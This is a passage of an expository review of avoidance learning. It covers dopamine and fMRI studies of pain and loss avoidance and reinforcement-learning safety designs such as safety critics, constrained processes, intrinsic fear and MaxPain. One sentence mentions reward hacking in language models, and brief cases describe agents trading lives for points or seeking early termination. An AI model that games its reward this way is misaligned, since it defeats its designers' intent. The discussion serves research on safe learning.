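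Chow's recordings also show two effects that are the opposite of what a simple TD error predicts. In some sessions every trial was a shock trial, and in others shock trials were mixed with food and social trials. A rat in a mixed session should expect better outcomes on average, so the shock warning should be more disappointing and produce a deeper dip, but the dip was shallower. The food lever should also have been a more pleasant surprise in mixed sessions, but the rise was only about half as large. The mixed sessions always came second, so some change over time could be responsible for both effects.

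An animal's control over the harm also matters, though the basic equations leave it out. Lloyd and Dayan review studies of dopamine's background level, which changes over minutes rather than in bursts. This level rises when an animal first encounters a stressful event, but eventually falls below its starting point if the animal cannot escape. In one experiment, pairs of animals received the same shocks, but only one animal in each pair could end them. After an hour, accumbens dopamine appeared to be raised in the animal with control and lowered in its partner. Starr and Mineka found a similar difference in fear. Lloyd and Dayan suggest that the background level reflects how much safety the animal believes it can achieve.

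Others question the TD reading of dopamine more generally. In 2021 Munir Gunes Kutlu and colleagues concluded from experiments in mice that accumbens dopamine tracks how noticeable or important an event seems, whether it is good or bad. That is difficult to reconcile with the dopamine dips that Chow and Goedhoop found in rats, since shocks and loud noise are hard to ignore. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that an animal looks back from a meaningful event to find what reliably came before it, instead of correcting one prediction with the next. Across a series of tests with rewards, their model explained dopamine in mice better than TD learning did. But it is harder to apply to successful avoidance, where the event that matters does not occur.

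## Pain-avoidance studies in people

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into a healthy person's brain, so most brain studies of human avoidance use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner tracks blood oxygen, which changes a few seconds after nearby neurons become more or less active. The signal is slow, averages over huge numbers of neurons and doesn't show which chemical messenger they are releasing. But the scanner can cover the whole brain at once, so researchers can search for an error signal without first deciding where to look.

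### Matching brain activity to a model's errors

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two pictures, each of which is sometimes followed by a burst of painful heat. A simple learning model estimates how likely each picture is to lead to pain, and after every choice it corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate. The researchers find the learning rate, and a second setting for how random the choices are, that make the person's actual choices most probable. They then run the fitted model through the same trials and record its error on each one. They smooth this series of errors to match the slow blood signal measured in brain scans, and look for brain areas where activity rises and falls with it. When people only watch cues and make no choices, the researchers run the model on the sequence of cues and outcomes instead.

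A match between brain activity and a model's prediction errors does not show that the brain runs the same algorithm, partly because each error depends on the outcome itself. If painful heat follows a picture half the time and the model has learned this, its error is −0.5 whenever the heat comes and +0.5 whenever it doesn't. A region that only responds to pain would match those errors perfectly. Other algorithms can produce nearly the same errors. A region may also respond to surprise, or help prepare a change of plan, without producing a signal that the rest of the brain learns from.

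Most of these experiments also have only one choice and one outcome per trial. There is no next situation to value, so the TD error is just the reward minus the old prediction. These experiments therefore can't distinguish TD learning from older rules that compare each prediction only with the final outcome.

### Cues that predict other cues

A sequence of cues can make that distinction. Suppose picture A always comes before picture B, and B always comes before a pain worth −1. Both pictures start with a value of 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting. Picture A appears at unpredictable times, so the value just before it is 0. A TD learner then makes these errors:

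| Trial | Error at A | Error at B | Error at the pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.125 |

The largest prediction error occurs at the pain at first, and at A by the fourth trial. Once the learner is fully trained, an experimenter could follow A with a picture that has always meant no pain. The error at that picture would be +1 even though the person has felt no pain on that trial, so a region that responds only to pain could not produce it.

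*Temporal difference models describe higher-order learning in humans* (Seymour, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2004) scanned people as they learned sequences of cues for pain. Activity in the ventral striatum and the anterior insula, a fold of cortex involved in pain and bodily feeling, closely followed the signals that a TD model predicts. This is the most direct human evidence that a prediction of pain passes back from one cue to an earlier one. The study tests only the critic, because the conditioning was Pavlovian. The blood signal also cannot show that dopamine carried the error, and in Goedhoop's rats the dopamine response moved only partly to the cue.

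### Whether avoiding a loss is a reward

Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006), in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, tested whether avoiding harm is itself a reward, which would be a simple solution to the avoidance puzzle. They scanned 16 people who chose between two actions on each trial. On reward trials, the better action won a dollar 60 per cent of the time and the worse one 30 per cent. On avoidance trials, the better and worse actions prevented the loss of a dollar at those same rates. People learned to prefer the better action on both kinds of trial, though only weakly on avoidance trials.

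Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that responds to money and other rewards, rose after both wins and avoided losses. It fell after losses and missed wins. No region responded reliably more to an avoided loss than to a win.

In the actor–critic account, the positive prediction error after an avoided loss shrinks as the person comes to rely on avoiding. If avoiding were a reward in its own right, it would keep its value no matter how confidently the person expected it. The orbitofrontal response remained after Kim and colleagues statistically removed the model's prediction errors, which favours the view that it reflects a reward rather than an error. They also found no region where activity followed a reward-type error on avoidance trials, although activity in the ventral striatum did so on reward trials. Activity in the insula followed the opposite signal,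 increasing when a loss was unexpected. A missing effect in 16 people is weak evidence, but the ventral striatum followed errors significantly more closely on reward trials than on avoidance trials.

If every avoided loss counted as a reward, a learner would do best by seeking out threats it could avoid, unless something offset that reward when each threat began. In the orbitofrontal recordings, activity fell at the start of avoidance trials and rose at the start of reward trials, so the fall may be such an offset.

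Facing a preventable loss is worse than facing no threat but better than suffering the loss. Rigoli, Chew and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple value signals in dopaminergic midbrain and their role in avoidance contexts*, separated these two values in 19 people. On each trial, a correct button press either won £1 or £10 or prevented a loss of the same size. After practice, participants were correct about 96 per cent of the time. For someone who succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a threatened loss of £10 has an average value of −£0.50. If each prevented loss counts as a £10 gain, the average value is +£9.

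Activity in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons was higher for gains than for losses, and higher for £10 than for £1 whether the money was a gain or a loss. The ventral striatum reliably showed only the difference between gains and losses. The midbrain result resembles the shifting reference point in Lloyd and Dayan's model of rats. However, a region that responded only to the size of the stake would also be more active for £10 than for £1, and the experiment can't rule this out.

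### Learning from pain and from its absence

Jepma, Roy and colleagues (2022) used painful heat instead of money in *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain*. They built on one of their earlier experiments, in which 26 people made 150 choices between two options while each option's chance of causing painful heat drifted up and down.

In that earlier experiment, the researchers looked for activity that reflected a true error and not just pain. If 1 stands for pain and 0 for no pain, the error is the outcome minus the probability of pain that the person expected. At an expected probability of 20 per cent, pain gives an error of +0.8 and no pain gives −0.2. At 80 per cent, the errors are +0.2 and −0.8. A region that carries this error should therefore be more active after pain than after no pain, less active after either outcome the more the person had expected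 pain, and equally active after both outcomes when the person was certain of them. A region that responds to pain alone would meet only the first condition.

The periaqueductal grey, a small midbrain region that helps control pain and defensive reactions, met all three conditions in the 23 people whose scans the researchers analysed, although the effects of expectation were only just significant. In a further experiment with 50 people, the region was more active when the heat was worse than a cue or a placebo instruction had led them to expect.

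Activity in the ventral striatum did not meet the conditions and changed with neither pain nor expectation. This is hard to reconcile with the 2004 result. People in the later experiment could choose, so relief at a good choice may have produced striatal activity that hid a response to pain, but no one has shown this directly.

In the 2022 study, researchers scanned 83 people to find out whether the same system learns from pain and from its absence. Each person made 144 choices, and the painful outcome was heat of 49 or 50°C on the lower leg. About a third took levodopa (L-dopa) to raise their dopamine, another third took naltrexone, which blocks receptors for the body's own opioids, and the rest took a placebo.

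The placebo group learned more from pain than from its absence, with typical learning rates of 0.72 and 0.32. This difference would make a person overestimate the chance of pain. Suppose someone keeps choosing an option that hurts half the time. If their estimate were 50 per cent, a painful trial would raise it to 86 per cent, while a painless one would lower it only to 34 per cent. Over many trials the estimate would average about 69 per cent, the level at which the upward and downward corrections balance. When Jepma and colleagues refitted the data from their earlier experiment, they found a smaller difference in the same direction, with rates of 0.62 and 0.44.

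Levodopa raised the learning rate for avoided pain to 0.66 and left the rate for received pain much the same. This would be expected if people learn avoidance from bursts of dopamine that occur when they unexpectedly escape pain. Naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, raised the rate for avoided pain further, to 0.76, but it should have lowered the rate if opioids help people learn from relief.

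Neither drug changed how often people received pain or switched options. The researchers suggest that two effects cancelled each other out. In the fitted model, people on either drug learned more evenly from the two outcomes but also chose more randomly. The evidence for the drug effects therefore depends on the model.

The brain scans, which were usable for 74 people, suggested separate systems for the two kinds of error. Errors after pain correlated with activity in subcortical and limbic regions, older parts of the brain involved in emotion and defence, while errors after avoided pain correlated with activity in the frontal and parietal cortex. These systems could be separate critics, like those proposed for animals. Alternatively, the cortical activity may reflect attention or a revised plan, because a person has to notice that no pain has come and work out what that means. The drugs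 did not change the activity linked to either kind of error, so the study doesn't connect the faster learning to any particular brain signal.

### Early and established avoidance

In an actor–critic learner, errors are largest early in training and fade as avoidance becomes reliable. Many human studies could not test for this because people had learned the task before they entered the scanner. In *The Neural Basis of Avoidance Learning and Its Relation to Safety Processing*, Claes, Laing and colleagues (2026) scanned 82 people while they were learning, using a 7-tesla scanner, which has a stronger magnet than a standard research scanner and can show smaller structures.

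People first learned that two shapes each came before half a second of very loud noise, and that a third display was safe. They could then press a button that cancelled the noise for one of the two shapes but not the other, and they knew they had a limited number of presses. Within eight presentations of each shape, they pressed more for the avoidable threat and less for the unavoidable one.

Several regions were more active during the first four trials with the avoidable threat than during the last four. They included the periaqueductal grey, the insula, part of the striatum and the substantia nigra, a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons. A shrinking prediction error would produce this pattern, but so would fading fear or growing familiarity with the shape. Claes and colleagues did not fit a learning model, so they could not test whether the activity followed prediction errors from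 trial to trial.

Late avoidance brought more activity in motor and other areas. It did not bring the increase they had also predicted in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that responds to learned safety. That region was more active when people successfully avoided the noise than when their presses failed or when they saw the safe display. These differences link it to successful avoidance, but they don't show that control moves there with practice.

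The late trials in this experiment were only the fifth to eighth, whereas rats in avoidance experiments have often trained for days. Four more trials may be too few to establish a new response, so the failed prediction is weak evidence about what happens after long practice.

### When avoidance spreads to harmless things

An animal that has learned to avoid one poisonous berry benefits from avoiding others that look like it, but caution that spreads too far can keep a person away from harmless things. Norbury, Robbins and Seymour, in *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, studied how far it spreads in 26 people in a scanner who faced painful shocks and 482 people online who could lose ten cents at a time.

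Both groups saw flower-like shapes, some dangerous and some safe. Pressing an escape button always prevented the shock or loss, but every five presses led to an extra shock or the loss of ten cents at the end of the block. On a few trials, people saw a new, harmless shape that closely resembled a dangerous one. For the scanned group, the experimenters adjusted these shapes so that each person could tell them apart from the dangerous ones about 75 per cent of the time.

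People pressed more often for the lookalikes than for the familiar safe shapes. In the scanned group they pressed on about 20 per cent of the lookalike trials, which is roughly what confusion between shapes alone would produce. The researchers therefore compared a model that included only this confusion with models in which part of what the learner found out about one shape also changed the values of similar shapes. This effect fell off along a bell curve as the shapes became less similar. In the best model for both groups, the curve had one width for learning from harm and another for learning from its absence.

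The width was much larger for harm than for harmless outcomes, averaging 0.75 compared with 0.03 in the scanned group and 0.70 compared with 0.06 in the online group. One shock could therefore make a whole family of shapes seem dangerous, while a harmless outcome raised the value of almost no shape except the one that came before it. A critic that represents similar situations in similar ways will also generalize its predictions, but it needs an additional mechanism to generalize more widely from harm than from harmless outcomes.

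In the online experiment, people who generalized more widely from harmful outcomes also reported more anxiety and intrusive thoughts. Generalization from harmless outcomes showed no such link. The finding is a correlation, so wide generalization from harm may cause anxiety, result from it or share a cause with it. In each case, avoiding harmless things that resemble harmful ones would keep people from learning that those things are safe.

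### Pessimism about one's own later choices

Fear can also spread from a danger to the steps that lead towards it, even when those steps look nothing like it. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) argue in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation* that this can happen when people expect to handle a later danger badly. Someone who reliably stops at red lights has little to fear from going out, because she can avoid the cars when she gets to the road.

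Their model makes this precise by changing how a planner values the next situation:

V(s′) = w × (value of the best action there) + (1 − w) × (value of the worst action there)

The weight *w* is the planner's confidence in its own later choices, ranging from 0, where it expects always to take the worst action, to 1, where it expects always to take the best.

In a simple example, a swimmer can be on the beach, in the shallows or in a dangerous current. From the beach she can go home or walk into the shallows, and from the shallows she can turn back or swim into the current. Getting caught in the current has a value of −10, going home or turning back has a value of 0, and we can ignore discounting.

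In the shallows, her best action is worth 0 and her worst is worth −10. If *w* is 0.5, the shallows have a value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5. On the beach, her best action is worth 0 and her worst, walking into the shallows, is worth −5. The beach therefore has a value of −2.5 to someone at home deciding whether to go there.

| Confidence in later choices (*w*) | Value of the beach | Value of the shallows | Value of the current |
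|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | −2 | −10 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −5 | −10 |
| 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If paddling in the shallows is worth +3, a fully confident swimmer goes in, enjoys it and turns back. With *w* at 0.5, going in is worth 3 − 5 = −2, so she stays on the beach, as she would at any *w* below 0.7. Her pessimism is mistaken, because the model picks the action with the highest value at each step. She would turn back if she were in the shallows, but she never sees herself do so because she stays on the beach.

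A stronger dislike of harm lowers the value of earlier states only if there is some chance that avoidance will fail. Even if the current were worth −20, the confident swimmer would still give the shallows a value of 0.

The ordinary critic from the shuttle box would correct the mistake with experience, because it learns the value of what the learner actually does. With the pessimistic rule and *w* at 0.5, the value of the light would settle at −0.5, halfway between the results of crossing and staying, and would never return to 0 however many times the rat crossed.

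Zorowitz and colleagues tested the model only by comparing simulations with published results. In one task, people earn money by pumping up a virtual balloon and lose that money if the balloon bursts. Anxious people tend to stop sooner, and so does the pessimistic model, because it predicts that it will pump too many times if it continues. A simple dislike of risk would also explain the early stopping.

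In a more informative task, people chose when to flee from a virtual predator. More anxious people fled earlier from slow predators, which left time to decide again, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. The model predicts this difference because pessimism about later choices matters only when there are later choices. A general dislike of danger should have made anxious people flee earlier from both.

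People usually prefer an option that lets them choose again later, even when the extra choice brings no advantage. Under the model, anxious people should show less of this preference, or even the reverse, if they expect to choose badly. An experimenter could test this without any threat of pain, which would help to separate distrust of one's own choices from fear of the outcome.

Mahajan and Seymour group the model with engineering methods that plan for the worst case. Someone has to decide how pessimistic such a method should be. For example, a *w* of 0.5 keeps the swimmer out of water she could safely enjoy, but that value would be sensible if she really did swim on into the current half the time.

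## Artificial agents given a separate predictor of harm

An engineer who wants a robot to avoid damage has to decide how much the damage should count. The simplest method is to score damage as a negative reward and have a single critic add up all the rewards, but later gains can then cancel earlier damage.

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a building. The quick route runs past an open staircase and earns 10 points a trip, but on one trip in twenty the robot falls down the stairs. The long route earns 7 points and is safe. If a fall scores −20, the quick route is worth 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9 points on average. A robot that maximises its total score will therefore take the quick route despite the falls.

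The designer could raise the penalty for a fall, and the robot would take the long route at any penalty above 60 points. But the right penalty depends on rewards and risks that the designer may not know in advance. A robot that breaks on its first fall also never collects the later rewards that were meant to offset it. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for learning about harm separately. A separate system could set a limit on losses that the agent must not exceed early in learning, regardless of the possible reward.

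### Subtracting, blocking and budgeting

One way to use a separate prediction of harm is to subtract it from what the agent learns to value. This is easiest to see in Q-learning, a method with no separate actor. The agent learns a value Q(s, a) for each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest value. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards a target, which is normally the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The designer subtracts a further term:

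target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

F(s′) is a learned estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely harm is soon after the agent reaches s′. The factor λ (lambda) sets how many points the agent loses for that danger.

A safety critic leaves the reward alone and checks each action before the agent takes it. It learns the chance that the action will lead to failure, correcting one estimate with the next as an ordinary critic does. If c is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise, the safety critic's target is

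target = c + (1 − c) × γQ_harm(s′, a′)

The system allows an action only if Q_harm(s, a) is below some limit, such as 0.01. Otherwise it substitutes a safer action or hands control to a backup controller. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version that Alexander Hans and colleagues proposed in 2008. Their version used a function to identify unsafe situations and a backup model to steer away from them.

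The safety critic learns different predictions depending on whether the reward-seeking actor or the backup controller chooses the next action, a′. If the actor chooses it, the critic may block an action even when the backup controller could easily have handled the danger. The critic permits more actions if the backup controller chooses a′, but the agent is then safe only if that controller takes over in time.

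A constraint on expected cost gives harm its own total and its own budget, b:

maximise the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
while keeping the average of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … at or below b

Engineers call a task of this form a constrained Markov decision process. One way to solve it is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each unit of harm. The designer sets a limit on harm, and the algorithm finds the penalty by raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it while the agent is below the limit. For the parcel robot, the penalty settles at 60 points per fall, where the two routes are equally good and the robot can mix them.

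With accurate predictions and no discounting, the designs lead the robot to behave as follows:

| Design | Setting | Trips past the stairs | Falls per 100 trips | Points per trip, not counting falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sum | a fall costs 20 | all | 5 | 10 |
| Danger subtracted | λ = 20 | all | 5 | 10 |
| Danger subtracted | λ = 80 | none | 0 | 7 |
| Safety critic | limit of 1 per cent | none | 0 | 7 |
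| Constraint | budget of 1 fall per 100 trips | one in five | 1 | 7.6 |

In this case, a larger penalty would do everything that subtracting an accurate danger estimate does, so any advantage has to come from how the agent learns and remembers the estimate. The safety critic judges each action by itself, so it rules out the stairs completely. The constraint applies to average harm, so the robot risks as much harm as the limit allows. This gives little protection if a single fall destroys the robot, and a limit on average harm does not by itself prevent harm while the agent is still learning how harmful its actions are. Mahajan and Seymour suggest that some harms can be traded against reward, while others, such as severe tissue damage, are better treated as fixed bounds.

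A designer can also guard against bad outcomes without a separate predictor. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, scores each option by its average result in the worst cases, say the worst tenth. If a fall subtracts 20 points, half of the worst tenth of trips past the stairs end at −10 and half at +10. Their average is 0, so the robot takes the long route. But the learner must estimate at least the lower end of the spread of results, which takes more computation than estimating an average.

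### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues separated harm from reward for a different reason, which was that neural networks forget. Their 2016 method, intrinsic fear, adds a danger estimate to a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate Q. As a DQN gets better at avoiding disasters, they make up a shrinking share of its training data. Its estimates for dangerous situations then drift until the agent enters those situations again. A larger penalty does not solve this, because the network forgets the penalty along with the disaster.

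A simple game called Adventure Seeker shows the problem. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward equals the position, so it is greatest near the top, but a player who goes past 1 falls off and the episode ends. The DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill. With further training, it began to move right every turn, and the player kept falling off.

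Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model. Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, the program puts the last few situations before it in a danger store and the earlier ones in a safe store. The number of steps counted as dangerous is the "fear radius". The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from the two stores, so half of its training examples show danger even when catastrophes are rare. Its output is the F in the Q-learning target, and λ rises gradually to its full value.

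Equal sampling also changes what F means. Suppose 1 per cent of all situations go into the danger store, and a particular situation leads to catastrophe 1 per cent of the time. A fear model trained on equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples will output about 0.5 for that situation. F is therefore closer to a measure of relative danger than to the probability Lipton and colleagues describe, and it will overestimate the risk wherever catastrophes are rare.

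In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and λ at 40, all the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. The researchers also tested agents on a version of the cart-and-pole task from the early actor–critic work. With a short fear radius, some agents balanced the pole for millions of steps while others kept dropping it. In the unsuccessful agents, the fear model gave a warning only in the five moves before a failure, too late to recover, so the researchers set the radius to 20. Replaying catastrophes more often to an ordinary DQN did not help, so an early warning seems to matter as well as a lasting memory.

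They then tested the agents on three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. The fearful agents scored higher in all three. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored a point in the time allowed, while the fearful one learned to cross. In Asteroids the fearful agent also lost fewer lives. In Seaquest it died about as often as the ordinary one. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have given up lives for points, which is possible because enough reward can outweigh a fear penalty, as it can any other penalty in the sum.

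The penalty could also worsen performance on the designer's task. Unlike the potential-based rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell, fear penalties do not cancel over a whole trial, so they can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the lost reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with a probability of at most ε (epsilon), the best policy under the fear penalty earns an average reward no more than λε below the best possible. This is because the original best policy would lose at most λε to penalties, and the best policy under the penalty must score at least as high when penalties are included. Leaving the penalties out can only raise its score.

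With λ at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ at 40, the value used in Adventure Seeker, the same ε allows a loss of 0.4 out of a possible 1, so the guarantee is weak. It also limits only lost reward, not the number of catastrophes.

### Fear learned from examples

An agent with intrinsic fear has to experience catastrophes before it can predict them. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, criticize other safe-learning methods for the same requirement, because a robot may not survive a catastrophe. They tried to give an agent its fear in advance, as a parent warns a child about a hot stove.

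Their agent moves through a simulated scene called Sidewalk, where it sees only part of its surroundings and has up to 150 steps to reach a goal. Walking into the street ends the episode but brings no penalty. An agent that has never found the goal therefore scores 0 whether it dies or wanders about. When trained without fear using PPO, a common actor–critic method, the agent never reached the goal.

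The fear came from a network with a memory, which learned to distinguish 38 short recorded sequences in which the agent approached the danger within three actions from 38 in which it moved in other directions. During the task, the network compared the agent's three most recent images with the stored examples and gave a negative reward if the match passed a threshold. Because it compared sequences, the network could penalise the agent for moving towards the street rather than for just seeing it.

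The threshold controls how widely the fear spreads. At a low threshold, anything that loosely resembles the examples brings a penalty. Sanchez and colleagues report that this made the agent extremely averse to risk, and that it kept away from the danger but reached the goal less often than at a high threshold. They compare this over-avoidance with generalised anxiety disorder, in which people may attach fear to irrelevant features of a threat. At a high threshold only close matches bring a penalty, and the agent took more risks. The averages come from five runs of 1,000 episodes:

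| Agent | Steps per episode | Total fear penalty per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Sequences, low threshold (0.25) | 129 | −6.2 |
| Sequences, middle threshold (0.60) | 135 | −3.6 |
| Sequences, high threshold (0.95) | 108 | −9.5 |
| Single images | 61 | −29.6 |

These figures support only part of the researchers' account. The middle threshold produced the longest episodes, but the low one should have if a lower threshold always made the agent more cautious. At the high threshold, episodes were shorter than with no fear. At best, fear lengthened episodes by about 20 steps, and the agent did not learn the task. Its average task reward was 0.001 or less at every threshold, whereas an earlier method that relied on a known good policy averaged 0.77.

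The agent that compared single images shows how a fear signal can backfire. It received a small penalty of about half a point at every step, whatever it did. Because the penalties added up, the best policy was to end the episode quickly by walking into the danger. A potential-based penalty would have avoided this, because it depends on changes in danger and not on the number of steps spent in it.

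### Robots with separate reward and punishment learners

Intrinsic fear and the Sidewalk agent both build fear into the values the agent learns from. MaxPain, which Elfwing and Seymour published in 2017, instead uses one learner to predict only reward and another to predict only punishment, and combines their predictions only when the agent chooses an action.

Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe later extended MaxPain to deep neural networks for robot navigation. Their robot had one policy for seeking reward and one for avoiding punishment, and it weighted the two according to how it evaluated its current situation. They tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which navigated several mazes using a laser rangefinder and images. Mahajan and Seymour report that learning early to avoid pain helped the robot reach its goals later.

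Mahajan and Seymour argue that separate learning protects memories of harm because later rewards, however large, cannot overwrite them. However, a painless visit still updates the punishment learner and lowers its prediction of pain. A large reward can also outweigh an intact prediction when the robot compares the two.

Another argument for keeping values separate is that designers can inspect and adjust them one at a time. *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) cites work in which judging a language model's outputs with several simpler preference models prevented reward hacking better than using a single model. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) names MaxPain as a forerunner of its simulated drones, which learn what radio signals predict and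 let those predictions bias their actions. That work aimed mainly at faster navigation and better cooperation, so it provides little evidence about avoiding harm.

### The safety–efficiency trade-off

With two learners, someone has to decide how much weight the prediction of punishment gets. Mahajan and colleagues studied this choice in simulated grids. Their agent learns ordinary Q values, in which reward and pain are added together, and a second critic learns about pain alone. The pain critic uses the usual TD rule but counts pain as positive, so a higher value, V_p, means more expected pain. This value raises the agent's preference for withdrawing:

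preference for withdrawing = (1 − ω)Q(s, withdraw) + ωV_p(s)
preference for any other action = (1 − ω)Q(s, a)

The weight ω (omega) lies between 0 and 1. In the terms used in the animal experiments, this is a Pavlovian influence on the agent's choices.

Suppose going forward has a Q value of 0.5, withdrawing has a Q value of 0.3, and the predicted pain is 0.2. With ω at 0.1, the preferences are 0.45 for going forward and 0.29 for withdrawing. With ω at 0.5, both are 0.25. With ω at 0.9, they are 0.05 and 0.21, so the agent usually withdraws even though going forward would be better.

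In the main simulation, the agent had to get from one corner of a grid to the opposite one. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, each painful square subtracted 0.1, and one move in ten slipped sideways. Mahajan and colleagues added up the pain and the steps over 1,000 episodes and averaged the totals over ten runs. Raising the weight ω as far as 0.5 reduced the pain but increased the steps, which they call the safety–efficiency trade-off. With ω at 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures. An episode ended only when the agent found the goal, and an agent that kept withdrawing took so long to find it that the pain accumulated.

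Another grid offered three routes with different amounts of pain. Raising the weight to about 0.7 made the agent safer, but above that it could suffer more pain and take more steps. The agent with the highest weight tried to stay on painless squares while it searched for the goal, but its moves sometimes slipped, so a longer search gave it more chances to land on a painful square by accident.

In a T-shaped maze, fear changed which goal the agent chose. The left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, but reaching the larger reward meant taking at least 0.5 in pain. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better, and an agent without the pain critic went to each side about equally often. As ω rose, the agent went right less often, so it learned less about the squares leading to the larger reward. Whether this counts as safe behaviour or a missed opportunity depends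 on whether reward can make up for the pain.

Mahajan and colleagues propose that the weight should depend on uncertainty. The agent keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of its TD errors, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. It then sets

ω = κΩ, up to a maximum of 1

The scaling factor κ (kappa) was set to 6.5 for the main grid, so an average error of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.65. As the agent learns what to expect, its errors shrink and the pain critic loses influence. The weight settled at 0.42 because random slips kept causing errors. The agent incurred almost as little pain as with a fixed weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

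A weight that falls can also help when the task changes. In one simulation from Mahajan's thesis, the goal moved to another corner after 500 episodes. The agent with the flexible weight found the new goal efficiently, while one with a fixed weight of 0.5 kept following its old behaviour. He also tested a grid with a moving predator and a maze from the MaxPain work in which hitting a wall caused pain. The best fixed weight differed from grid to grid, but each grid had a flexible setting that eased the trade-off.

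Mahajan and colleagues searched for a good setting in each grid, so they claim only that one exists, although nearby settings also worked in the main grid. The comparison also favours the fearful agent, because its withdrawal actions came from earlier training in the same grid with only punishments. The researchers treat that training as a stand-in for evolution, but a robot would still have to acquire the knowledge somehow. The measure of uncertainty is also crude, because an unexpected reward produces a large error and can therefore make the agent more inclined to withdraw.

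The simulations also don't show that an agent needs two systems. Mahajan and colleagues accept that a single learner more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly. The trade-off may be more general. Mahajan and Seymour cite work showing that stricter constraints slow reward learning in constrained decision processes, and a proof of a similar trade-off between sensitivity to risk and the amount of experience a learner needs.

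### A test in virtual reality

Mahajan and colleagues then asked whether people use a flexible weight. Twenty-eight healthy adults wearing virtual-reality headsets saw four kinds of jellyfish, identifiable by colour, and had to either touch each jellyfish or pull their hand back. The wrong choice usually brought a painful electric shock.

Touching was correct for one colour throughout, and pulling back was correct for another. The correct action led to a shock 20 per cent of the time and the wrong one 80 per cent. In the first half of the 240 trials, the other two colours were followed by a shock half the time whatever the person did. In the second half, touching was correct for one of them and pulling back for the other. If uncertainty strengthens the Pavlovian influence, people should have pulled back too readily in the first half and less so in the second.

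People received 89 shocks on average, compared with about 120 expected from guessing and about 66 from always choosing correctly, so they had learned something. But direct measures of their choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant bias towards withdrawal.

A comparison of models supports a flexible weight. The researchers started with a simple learning model, added a constant preference for one action, and then added a Pavlovian bias with either a fixed or a flexible weight. They scored each model on its estimated ability to predict data left out of the fitting. The model with the flexible weight scored best, both for choices alone and for choices and reaction times together. For choices, adding the constant preference, which in most people favored touching the jellyfish, improved the score most, followed by making the Pavlovian weight flexible.

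Uncertainty only decreased during this experiment, so a bias that faded for another reason, such as practice or getting used to the shocks, could look much the same. A stricter test would also make some jellyfish less predictable halfway through and check whether people became more cautious again. Movement spoiled the recordings of brain activity, muscle activity and sweating, so the researchers had no independent measure of fear.

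Mahajan's thesis describes another experiment, in which 16 people travelled through a virtual maze with three routes. Parts of the maze could give them shocks, and he compared the number of shocks each person received with the number of steps they took. He notes that the results reflect the constraints of the maze. If the safer routes are longer, people will appear to trade safety against efficiency however they make decisions.

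### Where learned predictions of harm fail

A learned predictor needs examples of harm. The agent with intrinsic fear has to die before its danger store has any examples. Someone staged and labeled examples for the Sidewalk agent so that it did not have to find the danger itself, but they covered only one kind of danger. A constraint requires the designer to have a way of measuring the harm it limits.

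A harm critic that starts at 0 treats everything as safe until it has examples, as the early pole-balancer did with regions it had never entered. The flexible weight in the grid simulations has the same weakness because the average error also starts at 0, so the agent is not cautious until something surprises it. Designers can instead begin with pessimistic values or with demonstrations from a teacher. Mahajan and Seymour warn that such starting knowledge, though useful early on, may generalize too widely when conditions change.

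An agent that avoids an action because it predicts harm may never collect the data that would show the prediction was wrong. Suppose a safety critic blocks any action with an estimated risk above 10 per cent. A robot can cross a bridge safely 99 times in 100, but it falls on its first crossing. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimated risk rises from 0 to 50 per cent, and the critic blocks the bridge from then on. Without more crossings, the estimate stays at 50 per cent. If the critic had underestimated the risk, the robot would have kept crossing, and further falls would eventually have corrected the estimate.

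The danger store in intrinsic fear makes this problem worse. It is designed to keep old warnings, even if someone has since repaired the bridge. It also includes every situation from the last few steps before a catastrophe, some of which may have been harmless. Letting the agent occasionally test what it avoids would correct such errors, but would risk the harm the predictor is meant to prevent. Mahajan and Seymour say it is still an open question how an agent should unlearn avoidance that was once useful.

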